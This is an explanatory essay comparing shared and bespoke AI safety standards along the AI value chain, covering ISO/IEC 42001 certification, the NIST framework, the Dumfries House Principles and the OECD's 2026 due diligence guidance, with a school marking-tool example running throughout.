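# Developing AI Safety Standards Across the AI Value Chain: Joining Existing Frameworks or Writing Bespoke Ones

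## The AI value chain and the two ways to make a safety standard

AI safety standards are written requirements for keeping artificial intelligence from causing harm. A standard might set out how a company tests a model before release, or what a seller must tell a buyer about the product's known faults. Standards bodies, governments, industry groups and individual companies all write them. An organisation that wants a standard can either join a framework that others share or write its own.

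Several companies usually contribute to each AI product, which complicates the choice between joining an existing framework and writing a bespoke one. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that shared standards make this division of labour workable. They define which company does which job and give each company a way to check the others' work. Without such a check, the companies have to trust one another, or a single firm has to do everything.

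### Who is in the chain

The AI value chain consists of the organisations and people through whose hands an AI product passes. In its simplest form it looks like this:

supplier → developer → vendor → deployer → user

Suppose a private school buys a tool that marks maths homework and recommends which pupils should move up to an advanced class. Suppliers rent out the computers and label the training examples. A developer trains the model, the general-purpose program that turns a question into an answer. A vendor builds the marking tool around that model and sells it. The school is the deployer, because it uses the tool under its own authority, and the teacher who works with it is the user. The pupils are not part of the chain, though they have the most to lose from a bad recommendation.

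| Role | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its own data or machines, and seldom the finished model | What goes into its data, and whom it sells to |
| Developer | Training data, the model's inner workings, its own test results | How it trains and tests the model, and when it releases it |
| Vendor | The product's code, and the model's answers to the vendor's own tests | Which model it builds on, and what the product may do |
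| Deployer | Real pupils, real decisions, complaints | Whether to buy, where to use the tool, who checks it, when to stop |
| User | The answer on the screen and the work in front of them | Whether to rely on that answer or report it |

Nobody in the table has enough information to judge alone whether the marking tool is safe. Yoo lists what a company further down the chain needs to know from one further up: where the training data came from, how accurate and recent it is, what range it covers, which tests the developer ran and what level of error the developer considers acceptable. Range matters because models do much better within the range of their training examples than outside it. If this model learned mostly from typed answers, it may do badly on a ten-year-old's handwriting, and the vendor is unlikely to foresee that unless the developer tells it. Yoo would also include the share of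 synthetic data, which is generated by a computer rather than collected from the world. Some synthetic data improves a model, but past a certain point adding more makes the model worse.

Developers already publish model cards, short fact sheets that accompany a model, but Yoo thinks these typically contain too little information for a company building on the model. He concedes that full disclosure is impractical with this much data, and that describing a model's defences in detail can help attackers.

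Information also has to travel up the chain, because some faults appear only when a system is used in the real world and at scale. A tool that errs once in 100,000 answers will probably look perfect in a trial of a thousand. If schools together use it to mark a million answers a week, it will get about ten of them wrong. Teachers are in a position to notice these errors, but the developer will not hear of them unless there is an agreed way to report them.

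The five-link chain is a simplification. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has more roles. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor, including importers, distributors and authorised representatives. The Act calls the vendor the "provider" of an AI system, and it also uses "provider" for the company behind a general-purpose model.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD, an intergovernmental body whose 2026 guidance on responsible AI addresses businesses along the whole chain, sorts them into three groups by what they do:

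- Group 1 supplies the inputs. It includes firms that provide or label data, write code for others to use or make chips, and also cloud companies, banks and venture capital funds.
- Group 2 designs, builds, tests, releases, operates and monitors AI systems. Both the developer and the vendor of the marking tool belong here.
- Group 3 uses AI systems in its own operations, products or services. The school belongs here, along with any bank or manufacturer that buys an AI product.

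The OECD warns that these groups are neither rigid nor exclusive. A developer that designs its own chips and gathers its own data is in both Group 1 and Group 2, and a school that modified the marking tool for its own exams could fall into Group 2. The "users" in Group 3 are enterprises, so the term covers the school but not the teacher it employs.

"Deploy" is even more confusing. In the OECD's usage, deploying a system means making it available for others to use, which is the vendor's job. In the EU AI Act, a deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", other than for personal, non-professional purposes, which here means the school. If a contract said that whoever deploys the tool must test it first, a vendor with the Act in mind and a school with the OECD guidance in mind could both sign it, each believing that the other had agreed to do the testing. From here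 on, "deployer" has the Act's meaning.

### Principles, standards, policies and laws

People use "AI rules" loosely to refer to four kinds of text. A principle states a value or an aim without specifying what would satisfy it. A standard is a written set of requirements or practices that many organisations are meant to apply in the same way. A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it. A law comes from a state or a body such as the EU and applies whether or not a company agrees to it.

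The Dumfries House Principles are a recent example of the first kind. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), King Charles III convened leading figures in AI at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks on international affairs, then ran the confidential discussions that produced the principles and published them on 4 December. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and civil society.

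*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes each of the principles. Five are about purpose: AI is an engine of human progress, it must serve people and the environment, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it can and should widen access to fulfilling work and to education. The other five are about caution and control: prudence with the most advanced systems is common sense, power over the technology should be accountable, humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and the principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.

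Hardly anyone would object to these principles, which is part of the problem with using them as rules. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), drawing on reporting by Politico, describes more detailed practical implications under each principle. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in fields such as health, justice and education.

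If that right of appeal is only a principle, a parent who disputes a class placement at the school has a good argument but no procedure to follow. A standard would have to define which decisions count, who hears the appeal, how many days that person has and what record the school keeps. A vendor's policy might promise an answer within a week, but only to the vendor's own customers, and the vendor could change the policy. A law could give the parent a right to the hearing and fine a school that refused one. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, made much the same point in the Ditchley Foundation's announcement when he called on engineers to turn the principles into practice, starting with who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

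Existing standards can be very specific. Yoo describes one, published in 2022 by the engineers' association IEEE, that deals with the assumptions behind safety models for self-driving vehicles. It covers seven common driving scenarios and lists 23 attributes that an assessor can verify by inspection and six that only real-world validation can demonstrate. An engineer can use a standard like this to check whether a vehicle falls short.

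Laws can be specific too. Yoo's examples include a California statute, in effect since 1 January 2026, that requires developers to disclose the sources, amount and contents of their training data and the role of synthetic data. xAI challenged the statute in court, arguing that it forces the company to give up trade secrets and compels speech. A company that dislikes a voluntary standard doesn't need to go to court, because it can ignore the standard. Legislators can also change a law, but they have to do so in public. The European Parliament and the Council, for example, amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

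The four kinds of text also influence one another. A law can rely on a standard for technical detail, or require a company to publish a policy and follow it.

### From adopting a standard to writing one

The vendor of the marking tool could choose any of four points on a range from shared to bespoke standards.

It could adopt a published standard as it stands, since the drafting is already done and buyers may recognise the name. But the standard may fit poorly. Yoo doubts that any single standard could govern uses as different as self-driving cars, health care, hiring and criminal law, although he thinks several of them might share a common core. A standard broad enough to cover them all would probably include little about marking fractions.

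So the vendor might adapt the standard, keeping most of it and adding requirements for work with children, as many careful organisations probably would. Removing requirements makes the vendor harder to compare with other companies, while adding them does little harm. But a buyer can't easily tell whether a vendor that advertises itself as "aligned with" the standard has added requirements or removed them.

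It could instead help write a new shared standard, perhaps for AI in schools, with rival vendors and teachers' and parents' groups. People in the field call this kind of collaboration between companies and outside groups a multi-stakeholder initiative. The work is slow, and meetings between competitors raise questions of competition law, though in the OECD's view credible initiatives on responsible conduct typically comply with it.

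The vendor could instead write a bespoke framework, a set of safety rules for itself alone. These rules can fit the product exactly and take effect within a week. The best-known examples are frontier safety frameworks, the published policies under which developers test their most capable models and guard against severe harm. When a danger is new, there may be no published standard to adopt, in which case a company has to write its own rules or wait.

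A deployer has less room to set safety standards. A school, for example, cannot rewrite a developer's testing rules, but it can refuse to buy from a vendor that follows none. The OECD observes that business customers increasingly make AI risk management part of their purchasing.

Yoo favours voluntary shared standards over rules fixed in law because they draw on technical expertise, change faster and cross borders more easily, and because users can drop the ones that don't work. He acknowledges that they can suffer from patchy adoption, races to the bottom, capture by industry and entanglement in trade wars, but replies that government rules have the same faults. He adds that privately written standards have generally turned out better than those set by governments, citing a 1986 study of compatibility standards in broadcasting and a 2001 book on bandwagon effects in high-technology industries.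 That evidence seems a shaky guide to safety. Companies that choose a bad compatibility standard lose sales because their equipment doesn't work together, whereas much of the harm from a bad safety standard can fall on people who never chose it, like the pupil in the wrong class. Yoo would answer that whoever sells the final product carries most of the liability and so has strong reasons to get it right, but that holds only as far as injured people can find out what happened and win a claim.

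### Two tests: consistency and accountability

Any of these routes can produce good rules or bad ones. Two tests help to compare them.

Consistency means that the same rule holds across companies, along the chain and over time. Two vendors of marking tools face the same requirement. The vendor and the school understand the developer's reports as the developer meant them. The rule stays just as strict when it becomes inconvenient.

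The OECD's glossary shows that the main frameworks largely agree on what an AI system is but define "risk" differently. For the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), risk includes good outcomes as well as bad. The OECD counts only harm to people, the environment and society, including harm that arises through a company's business partners. A developer and a vendor could therefore both truthfully report that they had assessed the risks, even though they had looked for quite different things.

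Accountability means that someone outside the organisation can learn what it did, judge it and impose a consequence. All three are necessary. A regulator cannot fine a company for a failure it never hears about, and a newspaper that does hear about it has no standard to judge the company by if the rule was only an aspiration.

The Dumfries House Principles do poorly here because they have no penalties and no body that checks on companies, as Thesis9 notes. It is also unclear whether anyone signed them. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relays a BBC report that lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement mentions only participants, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the text has no list of signatories.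 The Foundation's announcement is the safer source because it is first-hand. Thesis9 fairly argues that a public text gives campaigners and journalists something to quote when a company acts against it. The company may then be embarrassed, which is a consequence of a kind, but only if somebody discovers the breach.

Neither test measures whether a rule is strong enough. A weak requirement can hold everywhere, even under diligent inspection, and still allow harm.

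A rule can also pass one test and fail the other, as in two invented examples for the marking tool. In the first, thirty vendors adopt a standard that requires a qualified person to review every disputed class placement within ten working days. The rule passes the consistency test because its wording is identical for all thirty vendors and stays the same for five years. It fails the accountability test because no vendor publishes figures, no outsider may inspect the records, and a vendor that ignores the rule faces no consequences.

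In the second case, one vendor writes its own rule. It promises to review each appeal within five days and publishes the number of appeals and late replies each month. An outside auditor checks a sample, and the vendor's contracts give schools a refund for every late review. The rule passes the accountability test because an outsider can learn what happened, judge it and make the vendor pay. But a second vendor allows thirty days, and a third counts a complaint as an appeal only if it arrives on a particular form, so a school learns very little from comparing the three sets of figures. The first vendor can also extend its deadline from five days to fifteen when a school's contract comes up for renewal.

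## Adopting a general standard: ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

A school could compare vendors of marking tools more easily if they all followed one standard. The best-known candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Both are private bodies whose members represent countries. Any organisation that provides or uses AI products can adopt the standard, including the developer, the vendor and the school.

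ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI: who is responsible, how staff assess risks, what records they keep and how they correct mistakes. It contains no test that a model has to pass. The main American alternative, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, covers similar topics, but it is free and nobody issues certificates for it.

### From proposal to publication

ISO takes up subjects that its members propose. Each country has one member, such as BSI in the United Kingdom. For AI, ISO and the IEC share a subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020), the subcommittee set up an advisory group in October 2019, under Jim MacFie of Canada, to study whether a management standard for AI was viable.

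The standard was intended for certification from early on. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 5394*, the formal proposal, says that organisations should be able to show they have dealt with problems peculiar to AI, such as bias in training data. It predicts that consumers will rely on certificates, and suggests that governments could base the regulation of many industries on them, since a risk-based standard is more flexible than separate rules for each sector.

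ISO develops standards in six stages. The dates for ISO/IEC 42001 come from AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021) and the cover of ISO/IEC's final draft (2023).

| Stage | What has to happen | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Within three months, a majority of participating countries approve the project and at least five offer experts | Project began on 26 August 2020 |
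| Working drafts | A group of experts rewrites the text until its members agree | 2020 to 2021 |
| Committee draft | Participating countries comment and vote, in as many rounds as they need | Reached by September 2021 |
| Enquiry | All full ISO members can vote, within three months | Draft dated 9 November 2022 |
| Final vote | Members vote yes or no, within two months | 6 October to 1 December 2023 |
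| Publication | ISO issues the standard | 18 December 2023 |

Experts write the working drafts as individuals, not as national delegates. Countries take over at the committee stage. In the enquiry and the final vote, a text passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The second condition is harder to meet. SC 42 had 39 participating members in August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). If only those members voted, ten votes against would defeat a text that the other 29 supported.

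The project took almost 40 months, or a little over four years counting from the advisory group. The enquiry and the final vote together last about five months, and most of the remaining time went on drafting and settling comments. The enquiry draft is dated three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the outline of the standard was in place before most people had used a chatbot of that kind.

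ISO committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. On that schedule, ISO/IEC 42001 would come up for revision at the end of 2028.

### Who can afford to take part

SC 42 had 31 participating countries in September 2020, among them Kenya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. But a country needs experts with enough time to use its vote. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, finds that many delegations from the Global South lack the money and time to engage, as do civil-society groups and small firms. The largest technology companies, by contrast, put in up to 80 hours of staff time a week, presumably across several people.

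An American company takes part in SC 42 through INCITS, which runs US participation in the committee (ANSI, *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities*, 2025). NIST paid about $50,800 for its 2026 INCITS membership, according to Federal Compass' *INCITS 2026 Annual Standards Organization Membership* (2025). That fee probably covers more than a place on the AI committee. In June 2026 NIST gave notice that it intended to buy another year of membership, which includes a seat on the INCITS executive board and access to committees on subjects from AI to biometrics (Govly, 2026). For a place on one of its other committees, INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees* lists a price of $8,500 for companies with revenue above $10 million.

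Microsoft would hardly notice such fees, but they might force a teachers' association to decline the invitation. For either of them, the larger burden is likely to be an expert's time over three years of drafts. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) describes the same problem in the European committee on AI standards, where most experts saw the time required, the opaque and complex process, and the dominance of industry voices as prohibitive barriers to civil society participation.

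There are cheaper ways to take part in developing the standard. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have formal links with SC 42 but cannot vote. In the United Kingdom, anyone with a free BSI account could read the enquiry draft and comment on it until 2 January 2023. By then, however, the working group had been developing the standard for more than two years, and a comment at that stage is more likely to change a clause than the overall approach.

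Mueller (2026), in a law review article defending standards, grants that industry can capture them but argues that careful institutional design and government support can manage the problem. If so, an obvious first step would be paying for teachers' and patients' groups to attend standards meetings.

### What an organisation has to do

The Bureau of Indian Standards has published the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 in an identical Indian edition, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024). The standard's central requirement is a management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs part of its work.

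The vendor of the marking tool would first decide which of its activities the system covers. Its top managers would then write an AI policy, assign responsibilities and set risk criteria, which separate the risks they will accept from those they won't. In a risk assessment, staff would estimate each risk's consequences for the company, individuals and society, judge its likelihood where they can, and compare the result with the criteria. They would separately assess how the tool could affect people, including through foreseeable misuse.

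The vendor then chooses its controls, meaning any measures that change a risk, from a software filter to a rule that two people must sign off a release. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. The vendor uses the list to check that it has forgotten nothing, but can leave some controls out and add its own.

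The company records its choice of controls in a statement of applicability, which lists every control it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. After that, the company has to run internal audits, review the system at planned intervals, and find and fix the causes of its failures.

Several controls in Annex A deal with information that gets lost between companies. One requires an organisation to divide responsibilities between itself and its suppliers, partners and customers. Others require it to give outsiders a way to report harm, to keep event logs at least while the system is in use, and to supply technical documentation to users, partners and authorities. A vendor that adopted all of these controls would have a reason to ask the developer about handwriting, and teachers would have somewhere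 to report a wrong mark. However, the organisation decides what documentation each group needs, so a brief fact sheet might meet the requirement.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not fully settle the vocabulary. It groups "AI deployers" with developers and testers as AI producers, whereas the EU AI Act would count a school that uses an AI system as its deployer. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", whether good or bad, but a note lets each organisation adopt a view of risk suited to its context.

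### How certification works

An organisation can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without involving anyone else. If it wants a certificate, it hires a certification body, usually a private firm. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems, requires auditors to work in two stages. They first review the documents and whether the organisation is ready, then check whether staff do what the documents describe. They return at least once a year, and the certificate must be renewed every three years.

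Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. For example, Italy's accreditation body, Accredia, has accredited the certification company behind Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, because auditors who know factories or offices may know little about training data. Its official scope, as given in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, is to help certifiers demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. ISO (2025) explains that auditors need clear rules for their assessments, and that they need specialised knowledge because AI raises particular difficulties with ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. Accreditation bodies can also use the standard to assess certifiers. The earliest ISO/IEC 42001 certificates were based on audits done without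 ISO/IEC 42006, which came out a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001.

A certificate applies only to the scope the organisation has chosen. In April 2026 Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, received one for its use of AI in developing, running and improving its products, in consulting, and in internal work. The certificate refers to a dated version of Auditdata's statement of applicability and sets 9 April 2027 as the latest date for the next audit. It expressly gives no right to label products, processes or services. A school that read "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" in a brochure for a marking tool could easily assume that somebody had tested the tool.

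NovelVista, a training company with an interest in the standard's success, says ISO keeps no official consolidated count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and relays industry estimates of about 350 by mid-2026. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security. On those figures, there are fewer than four AI certificates for every thousand in information security, though ISO/IEC 27001 had an 18-year head start.

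Frontier developers are among the early adopters of ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. AI CERTs, which sells its own AI certifications, also lists Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as certified. Buyers should still ask what each certificate covers. A certificate for Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services, may not extend to Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models.

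### One certificate, two levels of risk

Suppose two vendors, Alder and Birch, sell nearly identical marking tools, each serving 20,000 pupils. In both companies' tests, the tool recommends the wrong class for 5% of pupils, which would be 1,000 pupils a year for each tool.

Alder's managers have set 1% as the highest error rate they will accept, so the company adds a control requiring a teacher to review every borderline recommendation before it takes effect. In new tests, the error rate falls to 1%, or 200 children, and the managers accept the remaining risk in writing.

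Birch's managers have set their limit at 6%, reasoning that a school can always move a child later. Their tool, at 5%, is already within the limit, so they add no review, explain in the statement of applicability why they consider it unnecessary, and sign to accept the 5%.

Both companies can show auditors a policy, risk criteria, an assessment that applies those criteria, a justified list of controls and a signed acceptance of the remaining risk. Both can get a certificate with the same wording, although Birch's tool misplaces five times as many children. ISO/IEC 42001 requires each company to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risk but lets the company set the threshold.

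Birch must take account of the law and consider the consequences for pupils as well as for itself, and an auditor might ask how a 6% limit fits the fairness promised in its policy. But no clause in the standard prohibits that limit. A school could find out how the vendors differ by asking both for their risk criteria and test results. The certificate contains neither, and the standard requires a company to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

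The school therefore learns from the certificate that both vendors follow the same procedure, but learns very little about how well either protects the pupils.

### Does the standard regulate paperwork?

Critics say management-system standards reward good paperwork rather than good products. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, cites Hadrien Pouget and Ranj Zuhdi of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that existing AI standards from bodies such as ISO and IEEE lack the concrete requirements of standards in other fields. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 largely supports this criticism. Of its 38 controls, 25 require the organisation to document something, and none sets an error rate, a test score or a limit on harm.

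One defence is that figures go out of date. At a panel in India in February 2026, Chris Meserole argued that standards for processes can survive changes in the technology, while specific evaluations need updating as models advance (Digital Watch, *Setting the Rules*, 2026). Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, so his members gain from flexible rules. But he is probably right about a standard that takes 40 months to write, since a pass mark from the 2020 proposal would have been useless by publication.

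The better defence is that paperwork gives auditors something to inspect. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has to keep records of the results of its risk assessments and internal audits, and of its failures and what it did about them. Some controls also hold a company to requirements it sets for itself. For example, it must define requirements for the quality of its data and ensure that the data meet them. An auditor can therefore catch a company that wrote a strict requirement and ignored it.

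How much this is worth depends on who can see the records. The certifier can see them and can refuse or withdraw the certificate, but it judges Birch mainly by Birch's own criteria. A school can see the records its contract entitles it to. A regulator or a court may be able to demand everything. If a parent sued Birch, the file would show that named managers knew of the 5% error rate, had the option of a teacher's review and decided against it. A company with no management system might have no such file. The standard therefore improves accountability most where somebody outside the company has both the power to demand the records and a reason to read them, and the critics have the stronger argument where nobody does.

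Gupta concludes that governments should eventually make standards enforceable. He doesn't think companies' voluntary practices can substitute for enforceable standards, because companies choose what to disclose. He cites Meta, which described the pre-training data in the model card for its first LLaMA model but not in the card for Llama 2.

### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework came out in January 2023, eleven months before ISO/IEC 42001, and is free to download. ISO and the IEC charge for most of their standards because sales help fund the two organizations. For example, ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31-page ISO/IEC 42006.

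The framework sorts the work into four functions. For the marking tool they might look like this:

- Govern: the vendor decides who answers for the tool's mistakes, and who can stop a release.
- Map: it sets out where schools will use the tool, what for, and which pupils could lose by it.
- Measure: it tests the tool, on handwriting as well as typed answers, and keeps tracking errors after the sale.
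- Manage: it ranks the risks, decides which to reduce first, and plans what to do when something goes wrong.

All of this would be familiar to a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001. The standard refers readers to the NIST framework for the roles in an AI system's life cycle, and the OECD's 2026 guidance maps such frameworks onto one another. However, no certifier checks whether a vendor that claims to use the NIST framework actually does.

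Organisations adapt the NIST framework through profiles. A profile selects and adds detail to the parts of the four functions that matter for one technology, industry or use. NIST published one for generative AI in July 2024. A company can also write one profile of its current practice and another of the practice it wants, then work to close the gap.

Vendors, teachers and parents could together write a profile for AI in schools, which would give them much of the benefit of a new shared standard without four years of committee work. But Alder and Birch could also each write their own, with little in common, and both could truthfully say they used the NIST framework. The framework is cheaper to adopt than ISO/IEC 42001 and easier to fit to a product, but on its own it does less for accountability. A small vendor could reasonably start with it and pay for certification when customers ask for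 it.

### Faster standards for frontier models

Neither text is specific to frontier models, which companies release much faster than committees write standards. On the panel in India, Etienne Chaponniere of the chip company Qualcomm contrasted AI with telecoms, where a company can't ship a product that doesn't comply with the standards because it wouldn't work with other companies' products. AI safety standards usually come after the products. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind added that regulation already refers to standards that do not exist yet. She said her company had not invested heavily in standards before but now treats them as an urgent priority.

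*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes that governments' AI safety institutes help to close the gap. These are state bodies with technical staff who study advanced AI, and some of them test models. By August 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada each had one. The paper sets out three ways for them to contribute and rates each for speed, legitimacy and expertise:

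| Who writes the standard | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes and similar bodies from the ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
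| SC 42, with the institutes advising their national standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings |

The ratings are judgements, but the reasons behind them are sensible. A small group of like-minded countries can agree quickly, but China would have little reason to accept the result. SC 42 has a much broader membership, but its national bodies are generalists that depend on outside advice, often from industry. An institute could advise them on the public's behalf.

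A small group of institutes could also combine the options by writing and testing a standard, then submitting it to SC 42. The history of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that this could save a good deal of time, because drafting and comments took far longer than voting. The risk is that countries that had no part in the drafting would vote against it, and it wouldn't take many of them to block it.

Most of the institutes would need wider mandates and more staff, which would require political support. In June 2025, the US government renamed its institute, which is part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singapore has a more definite plan. Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI policy for its government, told the panel in February 2026 that she hoped to bring AI testing methods into the ISO process within a year. If SC 42 began work on them in February 2027 and took as long as it did on ISO/IEC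 42001, the standard would appear in mid-2030.

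## The OECD guidance of 2026 for the whole value chain

A company that sells AI products in several countries may have to deal with ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and a dozen national codes, many of which contain similar requirements in different words. The OECD released its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, partly to make these texts easier to use together. All OECD member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the OECD's AI blog.

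The guidance is voluntary and applies the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises to AI. The Guidelines date from 1976, and the OECD's *Responsible business for a world in transition* (2026) describes them as the first international standard on responsible business. Their central idea is due diligence, the process by which a company finds, prevents and reduces the harm it may do, and accounts for how it does so. Due diligence extends to suppliers and customers. The OECD notes that most AI frameworks concentrate instead on a company's own operations and products.

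### Borrowing from human rights and business conduct

*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) argues for building AI rules on general standards of this kind. Human rights treaties already list the rights at stake, including privacy, health and fair working conditions, and courts and UN bodies have interpreted the treaties for decades. A company that works through that list is less likely to overlook a kind of harm than one that draws up its own. The treaties are written for governments, so companies also need the OECD Guidelines and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which explain what the same rights mean for businesses.

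The other advantage is a common vocabulary. A retailer or a bank that buys AI probably knows the general business standards better than the specialist AI frameworks. If lawmakers in different countries started from the same base, companies would face fewer rules that differ only slightly. The EU AI Act refers to neither the OECD Guidelines nor the UN principles.

Four of the five authors worked at Google when they contributed, and Google has a lot to gain from uniform rules because it has customers in most of the world. They also chose their insights by asking which advice experienced practitioners find themselves repeating, which is not evidence that the advice reduces harm. The argument about vocabulary is still persuasive, because a vendor and a school can read "deploy" in opposite senses, although the OECD's own usage causes a large part of that confusion.

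### Six steps for one risk

In one OECD example, a developer, Company Y, is building a system to detect a form of skin cancer. It bought its training images from Company B, whose workers review and label thousands of pictures, some of them graphic. Many report that the job has damaged their mental health. Company B offers them no psychological support and has no system for hearing from them, and local law gives them little protection.

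The OECD's example stops at the developer. If a chain of clinics bought the finished system, the six steps might work out like this:

| Step | Company B (data supplier) | Company Y (developer) | Clinics (users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Put responsible conduct into policies and management | Adopt a policy on workers' health and open a channel for complaints | Put working conditions into supplier contracts, and check whether its own prices and deadlines make them hard to meet | Make a senior manager responsible for AI, and tell sellers what the clinics expect |
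| 2. Identify and assess harm | Ask workers which images and shifts do the damage | Examine Company B's policies, inspection results and union reports | List the AI tools in use and ask Company Y about the risks behind this one |
| 3. Stop, prevent or reduce harm | Limit exposure to the worst images and provide counselling | Agree a plan with deadlines, and offer long-term orders if Company B keeps to it | Press Company Y to act, ideally together with other buyers |
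| 4. Track results | Check whether workers' health improves | Reassess Company B at intervals | Ask Company Y for evidence of progress |
| 5. Communicate | Tell workers and customers what it found and did | Publish the risk, the plan and the results | Publish how they decide which AI risks to tackle first |
| 6. Provide a remedy | Pay for treatment and lost earnings | Press Company B to pay | Press Company Y to support a remedy |

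The steps overlap, and the OECD expects companies to keep repeating them.

How much a company has to do depends on its part in the harm. Company B causes the harm, so it should stop it and make amends. Company Y is "directly linked" to the harm through its purchase, and should use whatever influence it has over Company B. The clinics are probably directly linked too, though one step further away. These positions can change. The OECD warns that if Company Y keeps buying images and does nothing, it may eventually count as contributing to the harm, in which case it should help remedy it.

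The same test applies to sales. In another of the OECD's examples, a company sells worker-monitoring software to a warehouse operator with a reported history of fines for union busting. The operator uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller has contributed to the harm, because the software's intended use was likely to cause it, the safeguards were too weak and the buyer's record was a warning. If a university obtains the same software for a productivity study and then monitors its own staff without their consent, the seller has not contributed, because it had no good reason to expect this use.

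Few companies can deal with every risk at once, so the OECD tells them to rank risks by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how reversible it is. The OECD lists systems that affect access to education as potentially high-risk, so the school's marking tool would deserve early attention. Birch, the vendor that accepted a 5% error rate, could still choose its own limit, because the OECD also leaves risk thresholds to the company. But the OECD would expect Birch to consult the people affected. It would also expect Birch to publish, subject to commercial confidentiality, how it ranked its risks and what it did about them, which would give a school more information than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

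The guidance gives suppliers less help than the phrase "whole value chain" suggests. Most of its practical examples are for companies that design, build and release AI. Step 3 lists separate examples for those companies and for users but none for suppliers, so Company B, which does the actual damage, gets the least specific advice.

### The roadmap to other frameworks

Each step begins with a table, which the OECD calls a roadmap, of related provisions in other frameworks. The table for step 2, on identifying and assessing harm, has 18 rows. This is the row for ISO/IEC 42001:

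| Framework | Related provisions |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Clause 6, planning (6.1.1, 6.1.2, 6.1.4); clause 8, operation (8.2, 8.4); Annex A.5, assessing AI system impacts; controls A.5.2 to A.5.5 |

Those clauses cover assessing risks and assessing effects on people, first during planning and then in daily operation. A vendor that already follows the standard can see from this row that it has done much of the work for step 2 and can reuse its files.

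The OECD cautions that the roadmap is "not an equivalency framework", and the entry for NIST at step 3 shows why. It refers to the Manage function, under which a company may respond to a risk by transferring or accepting it, as the OECD's glossary notes. The OECD wants companies to stop, prevent or reduce the harm, so a vendor that merely insured itself against claims might be following NIST at that point without doing what the OECD recommends. Other entries are too broad to be much use, such as the one for Singapore's testing framework at step 1, which runs from 1.1.1 to 9.6.3.

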